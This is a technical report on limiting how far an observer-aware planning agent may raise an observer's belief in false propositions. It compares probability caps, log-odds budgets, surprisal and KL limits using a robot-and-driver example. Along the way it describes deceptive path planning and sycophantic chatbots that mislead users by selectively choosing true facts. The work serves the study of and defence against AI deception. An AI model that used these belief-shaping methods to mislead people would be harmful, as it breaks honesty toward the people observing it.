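# Limits on how far a planning agent may move an observer toward false beliefs

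## The planning problem and the example used throughout

A planning agent is a system, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, that chooses its actions by predicting their results. Often somebody is watching it. A driver who sees a robot turn right at a junction draws a conclusion about where the robot is going, and a robot with a reasonable model of the driver can predict that conclusion just as it predicts its travel time. Researchers have used such predictions to make robots' intentions easier or harder to infer. The predictions can also be used to limit the agent, by requiring it to reject any plan that would raise the probability the observer assigns to something false above a fixed level, however good the plan is otherwise.

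Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) point out in *Epistemic Side Effects* that an AI system can create false beliefs without lying, either by doing things that others see and misread or by covertly changing the world so that true beliefs become outdated. They compare these effects, when the agent's objective does not mention them, to a robot breaking a vase because nobody told it not to. Whether such cases count as deception is disputed. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* that some philosophers require an intention to mislead and others do not. A limit on what the observer comes to believe applies under either definition.

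The planning problem draws on fields that have mostly developed separately. Observer-aware planning provides models of the observer, operations research and control provide methods for planning under limits, economics provides a theory of persuasion under constraints, and work on AI deception provides most of the reasons for wanting a limit.

### Decision processes, beliefs and Bayes' rule

The standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximises the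 expected discounted sum of rewards. The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is that expected sum when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

An agent in an MDP can see which state it is in, but an agent in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) cannot. A POMDP agent receives observations that are more likely in some states than in others, and it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. For example, a robot with a poor camera might assign probability 0.7 to the door being open and 0.3 to it being shut.

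New evidence $e$ changes the probability of a hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Two hypotheses are easier to compare using odds. Evidence that is 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each observation adds a term to the log-odds.

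When someone is watching, the planning problem involves both the agent's own belief about the world and the observer's belief, as the agent models it. The robot knows which bay it is heading for, but the driver does not. Since the robot cannot observe the driver's belief directly, it works out what a driver of a certain kind would conclude from what the driver has seen. Any limit therefore applies to the modelled belief, and it protects the real driver only as far as the model is right.

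### The observer-aware MDP

Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, built this second kind of belief into the MDP. Their observer-aware MDP (OAMDP) is a tuple

$$\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \iota, \Theta, B, R \rangle$$

in which $S$, $A$, $T$ and $\gamma$ are as before and $\iota$ is the initial state. The set $\Theta$ contains types: the possible goals, intentions or capabilities among which the observer is trying to decide. The belief function $B$ maps each finite history of states and actions to a probability distribution over $\Theta$, which is the observer's assumed posterior after watching that history. The reward $R(s,a,b)$ may depend on that posterior $b$ as well as on the state and the action.

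Types can also stand for facts about the world. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's test problems, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the two types represent whether the crosswalk is close to the pedestrian or far away. This matters because some of the false beliefs one would want to limit are not about the agent's goal.

In principle $B$ can be any function, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so a planner needs something more compact. The usual choice is an observer who updates by Bayes' rule:

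$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto \hat P(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

The hat marks a probability in the observer's model, which may differ from the true one. To fill it in, one has to say what the observer expects an agent of each type to do. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, lay out the construction in steps. For each type, write down the reward that the observer thinks such an agent is after. Solve the resulting MDP to get the Q-values. Then turn the Q-values into action probabilities:

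$$\hat\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a')}}$$

This is the noisily rational model, in which the observer expects each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, so better actions are more likely. At $\beta = 0$ the observer expects purely random choices, and as $\beta$ grows the expected choices approach optimal ones. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Miura and Zilberstein used $\beta = 1$ in their maze and block-stacking problems but 0.25 for the car, where the Q-values lie further apart.

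In the maze, an agent may be heading for goal A or goal B. With $\beta = 1$, the observer assigns a first step south a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. Seeing that step therefore multiplies the observer's odds on A by roughly 1.6. A single action is weak evidence, and the observer's belief builds up over several.

There is some evidence that people reason like this. Miura and Zilberstein take the model from a 2009 psychology paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who found that people's ratings of an agent's possible goals correlated well with the Bayesian posteriors. Other planners use similar models. The observer in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) has a prior over goals, a cost function and a parameter for how efficient it expects the agent to be. For motion, the cost is distance, because observers typically expect an agent to take the shortest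 feasible route.

### What the model leaves out

The most general way to plan around another mind is the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP). There the agent keeps a belief over the physical state and over models of the other agent, who may be modelling it in turn. Miura and Zilberstein show that an I-POMDP reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

- The observer is passive. Its only available action is to do nothing.
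- The agent knows how the observer perceives and interprets events.
- The observer sees every state and every action of the agent.
- The agent sees every state too.
- The rewards take the form given above, in terms of states, actions and the observer's belief.

Under the middle three assumptions, the agent knows what the observer has seen and how the observer reasons, so it can compute the observer's posterior exactly at every step. It does not need a probability distribution over what the driver might be thinking. This makes a hard limit on a belief much easier to state, because there is a single number to compare with the limit. Even so, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete in the worst case. Lepers and colleagues have extended the model to observers who see only part of what happens.

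The assumptions are strong. A pedestrian does react to a car, and Miura and Zilberstein concede that passivity "is not strictly true" in their own example, although they think it reasonable for planning. Suspicion is a more awkward problem for anyone worried about deception. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) describes the usual set-up as a level-2 agent reasoning about a level-1 observer, who takes the agent to be at level 0 and unaware of being watched. An observer who knows that the agent may be managing impressions can draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If the agent heads for Y to hide that it wants X, a suspicious observer may infer X. The belief function $B$ can be anything, so it can in principle include such reasoning, but a limit computed for a trusting observer does not carry over to a suspicious one.

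### The problem in one formula

Let $F$ be the set of types that are false in the case at hand, and let $b_t(F)$ be the total probability that the observer's posterior gives them after history $h_t$, so that $b_t(F) = \sum_{\theta \in F} B(h_t)(\theta)$. The planning problem is then:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left(\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_t(F) \le c \;\text{ for every } h_t \text{ that } \pi \text{ can produce}$$

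The number $c$ is the posterior cap. Unlike in the OAMDP as published, the reward here depends only on states and actions. The observer's belief enters only through the constraint, so the agent gains nothing by lowering a false belief further below the cap. The constraint is a strict version of the limit, and a designer could instead require the limit to hold on average or with high probability.

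The formula requires the agent to know which types are false. We can safely assume the agent knows its own goal, but it may be unsure of a fact about the world. In that case, what counts as misleading must also depend on the agent's own belief. If the driver's prior probability for a false proposition is already above $c$, no plan satisfies the constraint as written.

### Two bays and a driver

A robot is going to bay A. A driver watching it knows that it is going to either bay A or bay B, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The route passes two junctions. At each one, the driver expects the robot to turn right with probability 0.6 if its goal is B and 0.4 if its goal is A, and to turn left otherwise. In the noisily rational model, these probabilities correspond to $\beta$ times the Q-value advantage of the better turn being $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

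The driver does not know that there are roadworks. Because of them, turning right twice is now the shortest way to A, and the robot earns a reward of 10 for taking it. Turning right and then left also leads to A, for a reward of 8, as does turning left twice, for a reward of 7. Turning left and then right does not lead to A.

Suppose the robot turns right at the first junction. The driver's probability for B becomes

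$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

A second right turn starts from 0.6 and gives

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 0.692$$

If the robot turns left at the second junction instead, the two turns cancel and the driver's belief returns to 0.5. Two left turns lower it to 0.4 and then to $0.16/0.52$, or about 0.308.

| Plan | Reward | P(B) at start | After junction 1 | After junction 2 | Within a cap of 0.65? |
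|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right-right | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.692 | no |
| right-left | 8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | yes |
| left-left | 7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.308 | yes |

The false proposition is "The robot is going to B", and the driver's belief in it is capped at 0.65. Only right-right exceeds the cap. The best remaining plan is right-left, so the cap reduces the robot's reward by 2 units. Left-left would leave the driver better informed, but the robot has no reason to give up another unit of reward for that. A right turn at the first junction is acceptable, but it raises the driver's belief to 0.6, and a second right turn would then exceed the cap. To choose correctly, the robot has to track both its own position and the driver's posterior, which together form the augmented state.

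The robot in this example misleads the driver without intending to. It takes the short route, and the driver draws the wrong conclusion because the driver's map is out of date. A driver who knew about the roadworks would read two right turns as evidence for A. More generally, Lepers and colleagues point out that unless one of the observer's types has the same dynamics, rewards and end states as the real agent, the agent's behaviour will probably match none of them perfectly.

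The robot in the example cannot send messages, so it can influence the driver only by where it goes. Miura and Zilberstein add messages to the OAMDP, and in their experiments the observer expects a true message with probability 0.4 and a false one with probability 0.1. With those figures, a single "going to A" message would divide the odds on B by four, and right-right would end with the driver assigning B a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.692. If the penalty for sending the message were below 2 units, it would be a better choice than the detour.

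### Has anyone published such a cap?

Observer-aware planning has mostly rewarded agents for influencing the observer's beliefs, without limiting those beliefs. For legible behaviour, which conveys the agent's goal, Miura and Zilberstein reward the agent for bringing the observer's belief close to the truth, measured by Euclidean distance or by KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another). The same framework produces deceptive behaviour when the agent is rewarded for the observer's belief in a false goal or for the observer's uncertainty. Their 2024 model uses a weighted sum of a task reward and a belief reward. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) still uses a reward function that takes the observer's belief as one of its inputs.

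Work on AI safety is closer to this report in purpose than in method. Klassen and colleagues gave a kitchen robot extra reward in proportion to how well a human could expect to do after it left. The robot then walked around a "wet floor" sign, at a loss of 2, whereas robots trained without a proper account of the human's limited view knocked it over and left the human to slip, at a loss of 10. But this scheme ignores false beliefs that do the human no harm, and Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that it has "no direct way to penalize causing false beliefs". A companion paper, *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* by Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, does treat false beliefs as a separate category, called misconceptions. It represents them as weighted preferences in a logical planner, without probabilities. The experiments were a proof of concept for the computation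 and used positive weights, so the planner searched for plans that created misconceptions. Negative weights would penalize misconceptions instead, but would not set a limit on them, because other preferences could outweigh the penalty.

In research on deception itself, *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) measures deception through the actor's beliefs, actions and utility, and turns the measure into reward terms. The 2025 paper on dialogue by Abdulhai and colleagues scores how far a listener's beliefs have moved from the truth over a conversation, on a normalised scale from 0 to 1, and trains language models to keep that score down. On a house-selling task, the average fell from 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model to 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.21. This is a large improvement in the average, but it does not bound the score for any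 single conversation.

Hard caps on an observer's belief do exist in the literature on privacy. Wu and Lin (2018), in *Privacy Preserving Controller Synthesis via Belief Abstraction*, consider a system with some secret states and an intruder who sees its actions but not its states. They require that

$$\sum_{s \in S_{\text{secret}}} b_t(s) \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } t$$

and they build a controller that knows the true state, does its task as well as it can and never breaks this condition. In their example a company hides from its supplier whether stocks are very low or very high, with $\lambda = 0.8$. The supplier starts with 0.4 on those two states together. One of the two possible order sizes takes that to 0.39 and the other to 0.545.

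Other papers use similar thresholds for different purposes. *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates* (2018) shows how to check that an intruder's confidence stays below a bound, without solving the POMDP. In *Active Privacy-utility Trade-off Against a Hypothesis Testing Adversary* (2021), a user stops sharing data once an adversary's belief in a secret reaches a threshold, whereas a cap would guide the process without ending it. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) also imposes a hard condition on the observer's belief, but it represents that belief as a plain set of possible states and applies the condition to the last belief in the sequence.

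As far as the published record shows, nobody has yet directly capped the probability that an observer gives to false propositions. Wu and Lin's condition has the right form, and replacing its secret states with the false types gives the constraint in the formula above. But their condition is meant to protect privacy. It stops the observer from becoming confident of something whether or not it is true, and the company cares about the case where it is true. The supplier in their model also knows how each order changes the stock but does not infer why the company chose that order, whereas the driver at the junction does infer a reason, and the driver's error comes entirely from that inference. The formal condition therefore carries over from privacy to false beliefs, but the guarantees that Wu and Lin prove for their controller would need new proofs for an observer who infers intentions from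 actions.

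## Choosing the quantity to limit

Besides the probability of false propositions, a designer could limit other quantities computed from the observer's belief, such as how surprised the observer would be to learn the truth, or how far the belief has moved. Most of these limits would rule out right-right in the two-bay example if set suitably, but they differ in what else they rule out. A limit on how far the belief moves, for example, would also stop the robot from telling the driver where it is going.

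### Probability mass and the log-odds budget

The posterior cap $b_t(F) \le c$ is a mass cap, meaning that it limits the total probability on the false types the designer listed in $F$. In the two-bay example, $F$ contains only B.

With two hypotheses, the cap has an equivalent form in log-odds:

$$b_t(B) \le c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{b_t(B)}{b_t(A)} \le \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

For $c = 0.65$ the right-hand side is $\ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619$. The driver starts at log-odds of zero, so the robot may move them at most 0.619 toward the false belief. Each right turn moves them $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ in that direction, and each left turn moves them back by the same amount. One right turn leaves 0.214, which is too little for a second.

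The log-odds form is convenient because an action shifts the driver's belief by the same amount whatever the driver already believes. The first right turn moves the driver by 0.1 in probability and the second by 0.092, but each moves the driver by 0.405 in log-odds. A planner can therefore work out the shift from every turn in advance and add them up. The total shift allowed does depend on the prior. A driver who starts at 0.6 for B can be moved by only 0.214 in log-odds.

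Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, use the same likelihoods for a very different observer, a simulated chatbot user. The user starts at even odds between a true and a false hypothesis. Each fact the chatbot can mention has probability 3/5 under one hypothesis and 2/5 under the other, so each message moves a trusting user's log-odds by 0.405. They count a conversation as catastrophic if the user's confidence in the false hypothesis ever reaches 99% within 100 rounds. This requires log-odds of 4.595, which a trusting user reaches after receiving twelve more misleading messages than accurate ones.

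The simulations also give a reason to limit the belief itself and not only what the agent asserts. One version of the chatbot could report only true facts, so a ban on false statements would not have affected it. But in some of its replies it picked whichever fact best supported the opinion the user had just expressed. Even when it did this in only a tenth of its replies, it pushed users over the 99% line more often than an impartial chatbot did.

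With three or more hypotheses the budget no longer fits in one number. Write $L_f$ for the log-odds of false type $f$ against the truth. If $F$ contains every false type, the mass cap becomes

$$\sum_{f \in F} e^{L_f} \le \frac{c}{1-c}$$

and the planner needs a separate running sum for each $L_f$. To see why, add a bay C. The driver starts with 0.5 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.2 on C, and expects a right turn with probability only 0.2 if the robot is going to C. A right turn then multiplies the odds of B against A by 1.5 and halves the odds of C against A. Two right turns take the total on B and C from 0.5 to 0.592, which is within the cap. If the driver had started with the whole 0.5 on B, the same turns would have led to 0.692. If the whole 0.5 had been on C, they would have led to 0.2. Knowing that the false total is 0.5 therefore does not tell the planner what the next turn will do.

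A designer who wants a separate limit for each false type can divide the cap. With $k$ false types, holding each $L_f$ below $\ln\frac{c}{k(1-c)}$ guarantees that the total stays below $c$, but this is stricter than necessary. For two false types and a cap of 0.65, each pair gets a limit of −0.074. After two right turns $L_B$ is 0.300, so the divided limits rule out a plan that the cap on the total allows.

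### Surprisal at the truth

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability. If $\theta^*$ is the true type, the observer's surprisal at the truth is $-\ln b_t(\theta^*)$. It is zero when the observer is certain of the truth and grows without bound as the probability the observer assigns to the truth approaches zero.

It is also a KL divergence. The KL divergence from distribution $p$ to distribution $q$ is

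$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

If $p$ puts all its probability on the truth, the divergence reduces to $-\ln q(\theta^*)$. If the arguments were reversed, with the observer's posterior first and the truth second, the divergence would be infinite whenever the observer gave any probability to a false type, which would make it useless as a limit.

The driver's surprisal is 0.693 at the start, 0.916 after one right turn and 1.179 after two. A posterior cap of 0.65 leaves a probability of at least 0.35 for the truth, so the matching surprisal limit is $-\ln 0.35 = 1.050$. Only the right-right plan exceeds this limit.

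If $F$ contains every false type, then $b_t(F) = 1 - b_t(\theta^*)$, and the two limits accept exactly the same plans when applied to every history, however many types there are. When applied to averages, they differ because surprisal rises faster and faster as the probability of the truth falls. For example, a plan might leave the driver assigning B probability 0.5 half of the time and 0.78 the other half. The average probability is 0.64, which is under the cap, but the average surprisal is 1.104, which is over the limit.

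The two measures also differ when $F$ contains only some of the false types, and philosophers have argued about such cases. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis object to this test using the example of a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One false state has become more likely, so Skyrms's test classes the evidence as misleading, even though you have only learned that the ball is not under the third cup. They also show that the test can class both a change of belief and its exact reversal as misleading. If the first state is true, moving from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) raises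 the probability of the second state, and moving back raises the probability of the third.

Surprisal has neither problem. In the shell game it falls from 1.099 to 0.693, and reversing a change that raises it always lowers it again. An online essay, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, treats a signal as deceptive, to a first approximation, if it lowers the log probability of the true state and so raises surprisal. Fallis and Lewis also require a loss of accuracy, but they do not commit to measuring it with the logarithm.

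Fireflies are a difficult case for a limit on surprisal. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose a male assigns probability 0.9 to nobody being there, 0.08 to a mate and 0.02 to a predator, and that after the signal he assigns 0.8 to a mate and 0.2 to a predator. The signaller is a predator, so his surprisal at the truth has dropped from 3.91 to 1.61. But his probability for a mate has risen tenfold, and he approaches and is eaten. Fallis and Lewis accept that once males have adjusted to the imitation, the signal is sneaky but not misleading, because it only rules out the false possibility that nobody is there. Someone designing a limit to protect the observer should find that hard to accept. A surprisal limit would allow this signal, which a cap of 0.65 on the male's probability for a mate would forbid.

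Surprisal also ignores how the observer spreads the rest of the probability. A driver who gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B has the same surprisal, 0.916, as one who gives 0.4 to A and 0.3 each to B and C. The first will probably act as if the robot were going to B, whereas the second is merely unsure. The Brier score, the main alternative to the logarithm as a measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of squared differences between the observer's probabilities and the truth. It gives the first driver 0.72 and the second 0.54.

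### Distance from the prior

A designer who does not want to specify what is true can instead limit how much the agent changes the observer's beliefs in any direction. The usual measure is $\mathrm{KL}(b_t\,\|\,b_0)$, the divergence of the posterior from the prior. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints*, describe a threshold on this divergence as a way to protect privacy.

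For right-right the value is

$$0.692\ln\frac{0.692}{0.5} + 0.308\ln\frac{0.308}{0.5} \approx 0.076$$

The divergence for left-left is also 0.076. The two plans move the driver equally far, one toward a falsehood and the other toward the truth. If the driver learned outright that the robot was going to A, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, or 0.693, about nine times as much. So a limit on the divergence bounds the agent's influence but not the observer's error, since a driver who starts out badly wrong can stay badly wrong at a divergence of zero.

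Abdulhai and colleagues met the same difficulty in dialogue. An earlier measure added up how far the listener's beliefs moved at each utterance. It did not distinguish correction from deception, so they replaced it with one that compares the listener's beliefs to the facts. Adding up steps also gives an odd result in the two-bay example. Under right-right, the driver's probability for B moves by 0.1 and then 0.092, a total of 0.192. Under right-left, it moves by 0.1 and then back by 0.1, a total of 0.2, so this plan scores worst of the three even though it leaves the driver's belief exactly where it began.

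Pinsker's inequality connects KL divergence to probability mass. For any set of types $F$,

$$|b_t(F) - b_0(F)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(b_t\,\|\,b_0)}$$

*A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) uses the same step to turn a small KL divergence into a small error in the probability of an interval. The inequality is nearly exact for the driver, whose belief moves by 0.192 when a divergence of 0.076 allows at most 0.195. Holding the divergence below $2 \times 0.15^2 = 0.045$ guarantees a cap of 0.65 from a start of 0.5. That limit excludes right-right, but it also excludes left-left and the honest message "going to A" from the OAMDP with communication, which would raise the driver's belief in A to 0.8 with a divergence of 0.193.

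Pinsker's inequality is much looser when the false proposition starts out improbable. With a prior of 0.01 and a divergence of 0.045, the inequality allows a rise to 0.16, but the true maximum is about 0.052. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that for small probabilities, the two-outcome divergence itself gives far tighter bounds than Pinsker's simplification. This divergence has no closed-form inverse, but a computer can invert it numerically. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that above 1.594 nats, an inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber is tighter than Pinsker's. A limit that large would rarely be useful here, since at 2 nats Pinsker's bound already allows the observer to move from 0 to 1.

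The relation is weaker in the other direction. *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) gives an upper bound on the divergence in terms of the squared change in probability, but the bound holds only if the reference probability is bounded away from zero and one. If the driver's prior for B were 0.001, a posterior at the cap of 0.65 would mean a divergence of 3.84 nats, and a smaller prior would make it larger. A mass cap therefore does not imply any fixed limit on influence.

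### When the agent does not know the truth

An agent that is unsure which types are false cannot apply a mass cap or a surprisal limit, but it can limit how far the observer's belief $b_t$ diverges from its own belief $p$, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b_t)$. When the agent is certain of the true type, this divergence equals the surprisal at the truth.

Suppose a parcel is waiting at A or B, and the robot's sensors have left it at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The driver wants to know where the parcel is and assumes that the robot knows, so each right turn still raises the driver's odds on B by half. At the start the divergence is

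$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.193$$

Two right turns raise the divergence to 0.516, and two left turns lower it to 0.030. If the driver assigned B a probability of 0.65, the divergence would be 0.426. A limit of 0.426 forbids two right turns, as before, but it also forbids making the driver 99% sure of A, which would give a divergence of 0.429. The robot thinks A is likely, but its evidence doesn't justify 99% confidence, and it may not make the driver more confident than the evidence supports.

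The KL divergence is lowest when the driver's belief matches the robot's. A simpler rule would average the mass cap over the robot's uncertainty, limiting the expected probability that the driver gives to the wrong bay. But this rule would favor unwarranted certainty, because that expected probability is 0.32 for a driver who shares the robot's belief and only 0.2 for a driver who is certain of A.

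The order of the arguments matters again. $\mathrm{KL}(b_t\,\|\,p)$ is 0.223 both when the driver is completely certain of A and when the driver is in the initial state of ignorance. With the robot's belief first, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b_t)$, the divergence is infinite when the driver is certain of A, because the driver has ruled out something the robot considers possible. This order is usually better for an agent that must not overstate its case.

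Pinsker's inequality applies here as well. Keeping $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b_t)$ below $\varepsilon$ keeps the observer's probability for every proposition within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ of the agent's.

A credence-relative limit enforces something like honesty, but it cannot enforce accuracy. If the parcel is really at B, the robot must reject right-right even though it would have moved the driver toward the truth. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) defines lying by what the speaker believes, and notes that this may be a handicap for laws against lying, where an objective standard would be preferable. An auditor checking a credence-relative limit faces the same problem, because they have to find out what the agent believed.

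A POMDP agent's belief is easy to read because it is stored as a list of numbers, but a learned system may have no such list. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a behavioural substitute from Ward and colleagues, in which an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it had observed it to be false. A tester can check this by changing the inputs and watching what the agent does. The result is yes or no, not a probability, so it cannot supply $p$, but it can reveal an agent that acts on one proposition while leading the observer to accept its negation.

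The table gives each quantity for the driver's belief at the end of the plan. The last row uses the uncertain robot with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Quantity | Start | Right-right | Right-left | Left-left | Driver certain of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.5 | 0.308 | 0 |
| Log-odds of B against A | 0 | 0.811 | 0 | −0.811 | −∞ |
| Surprisal at A | 0.693 | 1.179 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0 |
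| KL of posterior from prior | 0 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.693 |
| KL from robot's belief to driver's | 0.193 | 0.516 | 0.193 | 0.030 | ∞ |

### Level or movement since the start

A limit can apply to the level of any of these quantities or to its increase since the agent began. The choice matters when the observer's initial belief is not 0.5.

No plan satisfies a cap of 0.65 on the driver's belief in B if that belief starts at 0.7. If it starts at 0.05, the cap allows two right turns, which raise it only to 0.106. A movement limit of 0.619 in log-odds forbids two right turns in both cases, because they add 0.811 to the log-odds whatever the prior. With the driver who starts at 0.05, the robot therefore loses 2 units of reward to prevent a very small error.

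A level limit restricts how false the observer's beliefs may end up, while a movement limit restricts how much the agent may contribute to that falsehood. Fallis and Lewis mention that most philosophers draw a similar distinction between deceiving people and merely keeping them in the dark. A movement limit permits keeping them in the dark, so the robot may leave a driver's mistaken belief uncorrected as long as it does not make the belief less accurate.

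One compromise is to require $b_t(F) \le \max(c, b_0(F))$, so that the agent may not push a belief that starts above $c$ any higher. If the driver's belief starts at 0.7, right-left now fails, because its first turn raises the belief to 0.778. Left-left passes, because it lowers the belief to 0.609 and then 0.509, and the robot gives up 3 units of reward instead of 2.

Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline. In his definition, a message is deceptive if some other available message would have left the receiver closer to the truth. This means that, compared with the other message, the deceptive one makes the true state no more likely relative to any other state, and less likely relative to at least one. The definition is very demanding when applied to plans. Right-left leaves the driver's belief unchanged at 0.5, but left-left would have lowered it to 0.308, so right-left counts as deceptive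 and only left-left is acceptable. One advantage over a posterior cap is that compliance is always possible, since Sobel proves that a sender with finitely many messages always has a non-deceptive strategy. That strategy is not guaranteed to complete the task, however, and a robot bound by the definition would have to keep informing the driver however much reward it lost by doing so.

### Peak or final belief

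If the route has a third junction and the robot goes right, right, left, the driver's probability for B goes to 0.6, then 0.692, then back to 0.6. This plan satisfies a cap of 0.65 on the final belief but violates the same cap on the peak belief.

Whether the limit should apply only at the end or at every step depends on when the observer acts. A wrong belief along the way does no harm if the driver does nothing until the robot has parked, but if the driver picks a lane after the second junction, the correction comes too late. A final limit also lets an agent mislead the observer for most of the route, as long as it corrects the false belief by the end. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* uses a final limit, while Wu and Lin's privacy condition must hold at every step. The threshold that Chandra and colleagues use must also hold at every step, since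 a user who reaches 99% confidence in a false belief may act on it at that moment.

A belief averaged over time can meet the cap even when the belief at one moment does not. The driver's belief after the three junctions averages 0.631, which is under the cap, although the middle value is not. *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates* makes this objection to time-averaged privacy measures, which do not rule out high confidence at a particular moment. When the designer does not know when the observer will act, limiting the peak is the safe choice.

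### Which propositions to list

Changing the list of propositions can reverse the verdict. Lepers and colleagues let the observer be uncertain about the agent's next action, the next state or any part of the state, all of which can change over time. After one right turn, the driver gives the proposition "the robot will turn right next" a probability of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. If the robot then turns left, the driver has given a false prediction a probability of 0.52. Under right-right, the driver never gives a false prediction more than 0.5. A cap of 0.51 on false predictions would therefore reject right-left and accept right-right, while the cap on false goals does the opposite. Someone about to step in front of the robot may well care more about its next turn than its destination.

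The designer must also decide whether to cap the probabilities of false propositions separately or in total. If there are ten bays and the driver gives 0.1 to each, the nine false ones add up to 0.9. This exceeds a cap of 0.65 on their total before the robot has moved, and surprisal, at 2.303, is also over its limit, even though the driver is only ignorant, not deceived. Separate caps of 0.65 on each false bay avoid this problem, but they let an agent reduce the observer's belief in the truth if it spreads the lost probability over several falsehoods. If the driver had known the answer and the robot's behaviour left 0.1 on A and 0.3 on each of three other bays, no separate cap would be exceeded.

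It makes sense to leave out propositions that don't affect what the observer does. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, if someone would behave the same whether a proposition was true or false, their belief about it cannot be inferred from their behaviour. A cap on such a belief would constrain the agent based on a number that nobody could check by watching the observer.

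### Which measure for which setting

A cap on the probability mass of listed propositions suits cases where the designer can name the dangerous mistake and knows roughly how confident the observer must be to act on it. If a pedestrian will step out once "the car is stopping" seems 90% likely, the designer can set $c$ somewhere below 0.9. This measure is the easiest of those here to interpret, and the only one that handles the firefly case correctly.

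A movement limit in log-odds works better when the designer cannot tell what the observer believed beforehand, or does not want to hold the agent responsible for those beliefs. The prior drops out of the sum, so misjudging it does not affect the limit. The limit is still vulnerable to errors about how the observer interprets each action, as is every measure that relies on a model of the observer.

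Surprisal is most useful when the list of types is short and getting any of them wrong is about equally bad. It needs only one probability from the observer's model, and averaging it gives heavy weight to rare but extreme errors, which an average of probabilities would underweight. It becomes a poor choice as the list grows, because ordinary ignorance starts to count as error.

Divergence from the observer's prior suits settings where nobody can certify the truth, or where the agent should not change the observer's beliefs at all, as in privacy. It is poorly suited to preventing false beliefs because it penalizes the agent as much for correcting a mistake as for causing one. An agent with noisy sensors and its own explicit belief should use the divergence from that belief to the observer's. A cap on the probability mass the observer puts on false types would force the agent to declare some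 types false without knowing that they are.

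## Deciding when the limit must hold

A plan can produce different histories on different runs, because the world is partly random or because the agent itself randomises. A designer who has settled on a quantity and a cap still has to decide whether some of those histories may break the cap. Let $M = \max_t b_t(F)$ be the highest probability that the observer gives to the false propositions during one run. The limit can then take any of these forms:

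- Average limit: $\mathbb{E}_\pi(M) \le c$.
- Chance limit: $P_\pi(M > c) \le \alpha$, for some small $\alpha$ such as 0.1.
- Per-history limit: $M \le c$ in every history that $\pi$ can produce.

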